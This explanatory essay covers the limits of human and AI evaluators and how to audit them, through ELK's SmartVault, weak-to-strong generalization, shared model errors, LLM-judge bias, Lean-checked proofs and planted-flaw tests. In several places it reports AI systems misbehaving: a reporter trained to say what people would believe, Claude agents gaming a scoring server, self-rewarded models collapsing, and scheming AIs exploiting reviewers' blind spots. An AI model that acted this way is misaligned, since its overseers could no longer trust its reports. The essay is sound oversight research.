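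But if his colleagues can't update the AI's estimate at all, the town may need to keep the engineer's method or pay for a version of the AI's method that they can use. As with the definition of error, he should decide how much ease of use counts before he reads either report.

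## When the evaluator's own knowledge sets the limit

Even an engineer who isn't attached to his own methods can judge the AI's estimates only by what he knows. He may not recognise work that is better than his own, and he can't see a mistake that he and the AI both make.

Suppose the AI adds $600,000 to the estimate for one bridge because river records suggest floods have washed away the gravel around its piers. The engineer knows little about rivers and saw nothing wrong with the piers, so he rates the estimate poorly. If the AI is right, the town loses a better estimate than he could have made. On another bridge, neither of them allows for hidden corrosion, so their estimates match and he approves one that is too low. Their disagreement about the first bridge is at least visible, so a second opinion or a better explanation might change his mind.

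### Answers the evaluator would believe

Even if the AI has worked out that the piers are unsafe, it might not tell the engineer when he asks, if it was trained on answers he accepts. Christiano and colleagues explain why using the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks perfect.

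To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone. The researchers imagine adding a "reporter", an added part that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, such as when a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

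Two very different reporters would get the same training score on those cases. A "direct translator" converts what the model has worked out into terms people use, so it would report the theft. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, so it would answer that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that training would produce the simulator.

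Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to produce the simulator. If people answer 1,000 training questions and get 20 wrong, a perfect translator matches 980 of their answers, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. An AI trained on the engineer's answers could learn to tell him that the piers are sound because that is what he would think.

Extra cameras would stop some tricks, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A plain simulator ignores most of that state, but a modified one could use it as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary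 a lot but reveal nothing about the theft.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers can test whether a system goes beyond its evaluator by having a weak model stand in for the evaluator. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small language model label examples of a task, then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model trained this way by a GPT-2-level one recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. It would have done no better than its supervisor if it had only imitated it. Burns and colleagues called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

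The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

*gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's score with correct labels − supervisor's score)*

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70, and the same student would have scored 80 with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

Burns and colleagues explained the result as elicitation, meaning that the strong model already has the relevant abilities and the weak labels mainly show it which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the effect appeared even when training left the strong model's internal representations fixed and changed only how they were read.

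Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that elicitation was only part of the explanation. They trained four small models to be good at each of 15 language tasks, then paired them with three larger models. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
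| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

On these averages, the student recovered 3.3 points of the 7.1-point gap, or 46 per cent. Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on weak labels answered 71.9 per cent of these correctly, which it can't have done by copying the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels scored 42.2 per cent, so it had also learned some of the supervisor's knowledge. A student that combined both kinds of knowledge perfectly would have reached 89.2 per cent.

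Student models gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

More recent theory explains why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study simple students that can represent only certain patterns. Such a student inherits the errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. For example, the roads agency might train a model to price repairs from a bridge's length and age, using estimates from one of two supervisors. The first supervisor's moods shift his estimates by about $3 million, and he misprices long bridges by about $1 million. For the second, the figures are about $1 million and $2 million. Their mean squared errors are 9 + 1 = 10 and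 1 + 4 = 5, so the second is more accurate. But the student learns better from the first, because with enough examples the moods average out, leaving a mean squared error of 1 from the first supervisor and 4 from the second.

In this model, a student flexible enough to represent every pattern would copy every error. Real training is more complicated, but the result suggests that a capable AI will most readily pick up the mistakes its evaluator makes consistently, such as an engineer always omitting hidden corrosion.

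Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't show whether a student has surpassed its supervisor. They construct two worlds in which all the supervisors and students give identical answers. In one, a supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. An evaluator would need some correct answers to tell the two worlds apart.

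Other results depend heavily on the conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found a setting in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or training times, the student improved less or not at all. In one case in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labelled examples is within a certain range. A plausible reason for the upper limit is that a student with too many examples learns to reproduce the teacher exactly.

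Better training methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on a test set. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem, using two small Qwen models, and recovered 23 per cent. A team of Claude agents then spent five days on it and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit their ideas to a server that measured how well the student did, but a person supervising a superhuman AI couldn't get that measurement. A technical report from Anthropic adds that the agents gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

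### Move 37

AlphaGo went beyond human play in a different way. It first learned to predict the moves in games between strong human players. In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, it played the move that commentators took for a blunder. Its model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

Similarity scoring would have rejected move 37 almost by definition, and the experts' first reactions suggest that approval scoring would have rejected it too. AlphaGo could find such moves because, after studying human games, it played a huge number of games against itself and shifted towards moves that led to wins. The rules of Go determine who wins, regardless of what an expert would have played.

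AlphaGo won that game and the match, by four games to one. Winning a game is weak evidence that a particular move was good, since a player can blunder and still win. Stronger evidence came from the experts who studied the position afterwards and changed their minds. They couldn't have produced the move, but they could recognise its quality once they saw what followed. Similarly, the engineer might accept the AI's warning about the river if divers inspected the piers.

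### Mistakes that models share

Researchers with an answer key can measure how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Overall agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

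The study compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

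Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

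Part of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, so it could explain some of the trend. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues also found agreement well above chance when they had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and measured the models' errors against human ratings.

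Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right 64 per cent of the time and they will give the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so they will agree on 65.3 per cent of questions. If they instead agree on 75 per cent, their score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than independent models and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

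Both studies date from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of late 2026. If it has, a panel of leading models will contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

Kim and colleagues also show that an LLM judge that uses its own answers as the key gives models credit for sharing its errors and marks their correct answers wrong on questions it missed. The example below assumes 100 questions, a judge that gets 80 of them right, and models that repeat the judge's wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions that both miss.

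| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 55 | 77 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 9 | 3 |
| True score | 60 | 92 |
| Judge's score | 64 | 80 |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by 12, so a real gap of 32 points looks like 16. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they plotted overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

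A judge can have this problem even when it doesn't write out its own answer. Goel and colleagues gave nine judges free-text answers from 39 models and asked whether each answer was right, without providing a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This extends self-preference to answers that the judge didn't write and that may share none of its style.

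### A model's own majority as the standard

Training can also use the model's own answers as the standard, and then the evaluator shares all the model's blind spots. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model math problems without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

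At first this worked well. The model's accuracy roughly doubled on three sets of competition problems kept out of training, and with two of the three training sets it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. The likely reason is that the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. If a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up only 10 per cent of the time. The most common answer among 32 attempts is almost always right, and training on it makes the model more reliable.

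With the third and largest training set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Longer training caused a similar collapse with one of the other sets. The model had learned to agree with itself more easily by writing essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its reward jumped at the same time, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen what looked like a sudden success.

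The collapse maximises the reward, since a model that always gives one answer always agrees with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result, that on a single problem this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. For example, suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent and other wrong answers 30 per cent. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most likely answer, its probability reaches about 96 per cent after five rounds, and that of the right answer falls to about 2 per cent.

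Later experiments found the same weakness in other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and a reward for confidence on several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable with majority voting, and even that model collapsed when the reward was its own confidence. The damage may be limited, though. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that scores on programming and general-knowledge tests were about the same before and after a collapse under majority-vote training. The paper suggests that the model had mostly learned to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end, while its reasoning stayed largely intact.

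Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, and use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) investigates when majority votes can replace verification altogether, but describes the wider question, when training without labels works, as unsettled.

### A check that doesn't depend on the evaluator

Evaluators can detect the collapse by using known answers, because those answers don't come from the model. Mathematics has a more powerful check of this kind, which works even when nobody knows how to solve the problem. A person or an AI writes out a full proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

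On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no version for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 240 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost three years to read one.

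Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Their members had to answer four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They didn't have to understand the proof, compare it with what they would have done or trust Claude.

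Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what people think it means. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false. A proof can also be valid but establish less than the paper claims. OpenAI had released about 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

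The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the statement, so it existed before the proof and nobody could have adjusted it to fit. The engineer takes the same precaution when he defines an error before he sees any estimates.

The other questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, so the communities ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Rubinstein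 (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

So a check can remove both limits. Mathematicians accepted a proof that none of them could have written, and the kernel would still have rejected a mistake that they and Claude were both inclined to make. People still have to get the statement right, which is usually far easier than judging the proof, but not always easy. Buzzard notes that the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

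Developers can also train on such checks. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, warn that copying a weak teacher can impose the teacher's limits on the student. In their method, an automatic verifier determines which changes to the student are rewarded. The teacher only strengthens changes that point the same way as its own earlier improvement. The students surpassed their teachers and needed fewer updates than with existing methods, so a weak evaluator can still speed up learning when something else determines what is correct.

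No program can check whether $5.2 million is the right budget for eleven bridges. The closest the engineer can come is to have contractors open up a deck. This costs money and answers only part of the question, but that part of the answer no longer depends on what he knows.

### What a proof checker leaves out

A proof checker establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want more than that. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. It appeared on September 11, 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

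The medallists argue that famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because people could solve them only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark, they can produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, often without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. The medallists fear this could harm the field even if every answer is correct.

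The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but adds that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

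Nguyen is right that understanding can come after a proof, but his reply assumes that enough people will be willing to do the work. The medallists worry that there won't be enough if the prestige goes to the solution and young mathematicians lose the problems they used to learn on.

Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Once someone has translated such a guide into code, Lean can confirm that it contains no false steps. But its readers have to judge whether it explains the proof, and they can do that only by what they themselves come to understand.

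## How to test an evaluator before relying on it

Few tasks have anything like a proof checker, so people usually have to rely on an evaluator whose blind spots they don't know. They can find many of these by testing the evaluator in advance, and more by checking what happened afterward.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone could check its equations, or look into how its authors work and how often they have been right. Carlsmith points out that people usually combine the two, and that the process matters more when they are less able to judge the output. An audit should therefore measure both how well the evaluator judges individual pieces of work and how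 often the method that produced them is right.

Suppose an AI method writes a report on each of the roads agency's bridge decks, recommending that the agency replace the deck or leave it. The engineer accepts or rejects each report, and the agency wants to know how far it can rely on him. The agency's figures below are invented.

### Known-answer items

The agency first finds out whether the engineer or the method makes fewer mistakes. It picks 200 decks that contractors have since opened, and both decide from the original inspection records whether each deck needed replacing. The method is right on 180 and the engineer on 160.

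To check whether this difference could be luck, the agency looks only at the decks on which exactly one of them was right. With independent errors, as in the earlier example of 100 decks, the method alone is right on about 36 of the 200 and the engineer alone on about 16. Two equally accurate judges would split these 52 decks roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

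*z = (36 − 16) / √(36 + 16) ≈ 2.8*

Chance alone produces a z this far from zero less than 1 per cent of the time. With only 50 decks, the split would be about 9 to 4. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so it would not show that one judge is more accurate than the other.

Actual splits vary around these averages, so the agency should also work out its chance of getting a clear result (a z of about 2 or more). The chance is about 80 per cent with 200 decks and about 25 per cent with 50. If the method were right 85 per cent of the time instead of 90, the agency would need about 900 decks for an 80 per cent chance.

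Shared errors can hide which judge is better when nobody knows the answers, but they make this test more sensitive. If the engineer and the method were both wrong on 16 decks instead of 4, the split would be 24 to 4 and z would rise to 3.8.

The engineer's score also needs a baseline. If 160 of the 200 decks were sound, someone who never recommended a replacement would score as well as he did. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses McNemar's test to check that its LLM judges beat trivial baselines of this kind.

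Testing an evaluator on answers whose correctness is already known can reveal problems that other checks miss. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had LLM judges rate correct answers. The judges gave only 73.3 per cent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 97.5 per cent when they could see the right answer. The statistical model that combined the ratings had passed its usual diagnostics despite this problem.

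The test items should be as hard as the work the evaluator will face, but someone has to know the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) suggests using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Specialists make mistakes, so *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, checks both the answer and the reference solution against the question whenever the two disagree.

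Some tasks may have no usable answer key. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers graded the same sets of physics essays. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was only 0.05, so we would learn little about an evaluator from its agreement with any one of them.

### Planted flaws

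An evaluator who is usually right about decks may still not notice when a report is wrong. The agency can test this by inserting errors into sound reports and checking whether his verdict changes.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike describes testing an evaluator with a randomised trial that uses "perturbed answers". The tester takes a real answer, makes a second version with a subtle flaw, and shows the evaluator one of the two, chosen at random. The evaluator must say whether it is the flawed version or, better still, find the flaw. Leike credits the idea to a colleague, evidently William Saunders. Leike had already described it in December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, as a way to compare different kinds of AI help for human evaluators.

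OpenAI ran an earlier experiment of this kind, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which people wrote summaries with important but subtle flaws. Evaluators spotted the intended flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own, and 45 per cent when they also saw eight AI-written critiques, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). Checking a summary takes only about ten minutes, so people can miss most planted flaws even on an easy task.

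The agency takes 120 reports that follow its engineer's own approach, plants one flaw in each of 60 chosen at random, and gives him all 120 to review. He rejects 42 of the flawed reports and 3 of the sound ones. The agency needs both figures, because someone who rejected every report would catch every flaw. The engineer catches 19 of 20 wrong measurements and 18 of 20 arithmetic mistakes, but only 5 of 20 omissions, such as an unreported leaking joint. With only 20 reports, his true detection rate for omissions could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 per cent, which is still far below his rate for the other flaws.

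LLM judges can have the same weakness. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a sound answer and one containing a planted fabrication, logical error, overclaim or omission. On a hard set of 139 pairs, the judges chose the sound answer 51 to 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best judge overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it only 36.7 per cent of the time when the flaw was an omission, a problem that couldn't be seen in its overall score. There were just 30 such pairs, so we can't say it did worse than guessing.

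The results also depended on which model inserted the flaws. GPT-4o inserted most of them, and when Claude did so instead, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 40 points, although their ranking mostly stayed the same. A tester should therefore use flaws from several sources and treat the detection rate as specific to those flaws.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows why false alarms matter. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with planted flaws. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies.

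However, 60 per cent of the checkable problems Astra reported failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to pass, but about 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. A user who acted on every report would waste a lot of time, although Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first.

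The 72 runs also gave less information than 72 independent runs would have. If each model gets m runs whose results have correlation ρ, then n runs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Astra's three runs on a model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the effective sample size was 72 / 3 = 24. Similarly, the agency gains little by showing the engineer the same flaw three times.

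A tester can also plant the flaw in the material that the evaluator relies on. Yeadon and colleagues had five LLMs mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models' average mark was off by 12.7 per cent of the available marks when they had no solution, 8.3 per cent with the correct solution and 31.6 per cent with a deliberately wrong one. The instructions told them to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, so some of the error came from following instructions. Still, an evaluator that marks down correct answers because of a bad reference isn't checking the physics independently.

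Leike's audience objected that an evaluator may detect traces of the editing rather than the flaw itself. The agency can reduce this risk by making harmless edits to the sound reports too. A harder problem is that the flaws people plant may be easier to find than the ones an AI makes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An evaluator who misses planted flaws is unreliable, but one who catches them all may still miss the flaws that a trained system has learned to get past him.

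### The alternative-route test

The reports with planted flaws all followed the engineer's own approach, so they can't show whether he marks down other approaches. To test this, the agency pairs 100 sound reports that follow his approach with 100 sound reports on the same decks that reach the same recommendation another way, for example from the repair history of similar bridges. He accepts 95 of the first group and 75 of the second, so using another approach lowers the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

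If we treat the two groups as independent, the standard error of this difference is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.8 points, so the true penalty is probably between about 10 and 30 points. With only 20 reports in each group, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, and the agency couldn't rule out a penalty of zero.

The engineer might reject reports that use the unfamiliar approach because he dislikes it or because he doesn't understand it well enough to tell good work from bad. The agency can distinguish these explanations by also giving him flawed reports. He accepted 18 of the 60 flawed reports that used his own approach, or 30 per cent. Suppose he accepts 10 per cent of the flawed reports that use the unfamiliar one. He then accepts sound reports 65 percentage points more often than flawed ones under either approach, so he can tell them apart equally well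 and is just stricter about the unfamiliar approach. If he had accepted 40 per cent of the unfamiliar flawed reports, the gap for that approach would be only 35 points, and his problem would be mainly a lack of knowledge.

Answer Score Bias can suggest a similar preference in LLM judges, but it relies on other judges to estimate quality, whereas here the agency already knows which reports are sound.

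*SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, comes close to this test. It checks whether an AI evaluator that sees the official solution to a programming problem will penalise valid alternatives. The evaluator rejected at most 0.3 per cent of correct submissions, whether or not it saw the official solution. Seeing that solution also reduced the share of incorrect programs it accepted from 14.3 to 8.7 per cent.

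These results are encouraging, but a test script decided which submissions counted as correct. The paper describes cases in which the script rejected a working program because the script was tied to the official solution's approach. Such programs weren't counted as correct, so the 0.3 per cent figure may leave out some of the alternatives that matter most.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead changed the writing style of student answers, for example to informal English, but kept their content the same. Two LLM graders penalised the style changes heavily in essays but very little in mathematics and programming. However, they gave nearly perfect marks to most of the mathematics answers whatever the style, so the test could hardly have revealed a penalty there. Including some wrong answers would have shown whether the graders could tell them from right ones.

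Evaluators also change some verdicts when nothing in the report has changed, so the agency should show the engineer some reports twice and subtract these chance changes from the test results. Lukassen and colleagues made this correction in their twelve bias tests. The median LLM judge from 2026 still changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain.

### A second evaluator

If the agency's testers share a blind spot with the engineer, they won't think to plant that kind of flaw, and their answer key may contain the same mistake. Someone whose knowledge comes from other sources is more likely to notice either problem.

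The agency asks another engineer from the same office and a contractor's foreman, who has spent years opening up decks, to review the 60 flawed reports. Of the 15 omissions that the first engineer missed, the foreman catches 12 and the colleague 2. The foreman misses half of the wrong measurements, so she would be a poor replacement for the first engineer, but she adds far more to his judgement than his colleague does. The agency should choose a second evaluator mainly by how many of the first one's mistakes they catch.

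*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human evaluators noticed this and gave the supposed proofs a score of 0, but nearly every leading LLM judge gave them 0.9 or more out of 1.

Adding more judges of the same kind may not help much, because models often share errors. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found that LLM graders of programming assignments agreed closely with one another, especially when they came from the same vendor, but not with human graders. When Yeadon and colleagues averaged the marks of five models on university exam questions, the average was off by 21.6 per cent of the available marks, slightly worse than the best single model at 20.2 per cent. If the agency can find a third estimator with independent errors, it can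 also use the three-cornered hat method to check its figures without known answers.

A second opinion usually takes much less time than doing the work again. Leike's essay estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. An audit should compare any rate of agreement between evaluators with what chance would produce. Leike finds it encouraging that separate committees agree on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5 per cent.

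### Following up outcomes

An evaluator or method that does well on the earlier tests may do worse on new work, because those tests use old decks and invented flaws. The agency can find out only by checking what happens later.

Over the next year, the agency has contractors open 50 decks and finds that the method was right on 41, or 82 per cent. If the method were still 90 per cent accurate, a result this low would occur about 6 per cent of the time. That is a reason to open more decks, but not yet to abandon the method. The agency has to choose the decks at random, because if contractors opened only those that the method recommended replacing, nobody would discover the bad decks it had passed.

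Follow-up has weakened the initial results of several AI studies. The gains Claude agents made in weak-to-strong training, for example, didn't carry over to production, although Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea. Liu and Yang had Astra list unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, then checked them against patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 per cent held up, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of factors. Astra could describe the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise the models had learned.

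Evaluators also need retesting when the material changes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge had agreed well with people about an earlier set of stories. On stories by newer models, people preferred the reasoning model's version in 58 per cent of decisive comparisons, while the judge's five configurations preferred it in 87 to 99 per cent on average. The configurations largely agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

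### Choosing what to rely on

The agency can now decide how to use the engineer's verdicts. He might still rank methods well even if his absolute scores are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues' wrong solutions more than doubled the average marking error, but the correlation between the models' ranking of answers and the human ranking fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. A bias that depends on quality can also leave the order intact. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a grader without a reference or marking scheme overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7, which narrows the gap between weak and strong proofs but doesn't necessarily change their order.

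The engineer's bias is more harmful because it affects only some methods. Suppose one method's reports all take the unfamiliar route and 90 per cent are sound, while another's all follow his own approach and 80 per cent are sound. He accepts 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 10 = 68.5 per cent of the first method's reports and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82 per cent of the second's, so he ranks the worse method first. The agency can correct this using the rates from its tests. For each method, it subtracts his acceptance rate for flawed reports from his overall acceptance rate, then divides by the 65-point gap between his rates for sound and flawed reports. This gives (68.5 − 10) / 65 = 90 per cent and (82 − 30) / 65 = 80 per cent. The correction works only if the methods' real flaws are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

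The agency could defer to the method on individual decks and be right on 180 of 200. In Carlsmith's terms, it would be relying on the process because its judgement of the output is weaker. This assumes the method's record carries over to new decks. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI, one that hides its real aims, could distort this kind of evidence.

The agency could also open the 52 decks on which the engineer and the method disagree. It would then be right on 196 of 200, missing only the 4 that both get wrong. If opening a deck costs $5,000, opening all 52 costs $260,000 and corrects 16 decisions, at $16,250 per correction. This is worth doing if a wrong decision costs more than $16,250.

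| Decision | When to choose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the evaluator's comparison | He catches every important kind of planted flaw, treats different routes alike, and known answers confirm his view of which approach is better | Hundreds of known-answer items, and new tests whenever the work changes |
| Use it only for ranking | His scores are too high or too low, but the error affects all candidates about equally or the agency can correct for it | Nobody learns whether the best candidate is good enough |
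| Defer to the method | It clearly beats him on known-answer items that resemble the new work | The agency loses the cases where only he is right (16 of 200 here), and must keep checking random outcomes |
| Switch to an external check | He and the method miss the same flaws, or a mistake costs more than finding it | $5,000 per deck here; checking only disputes leaves shared errors in place, so some checks must be random |
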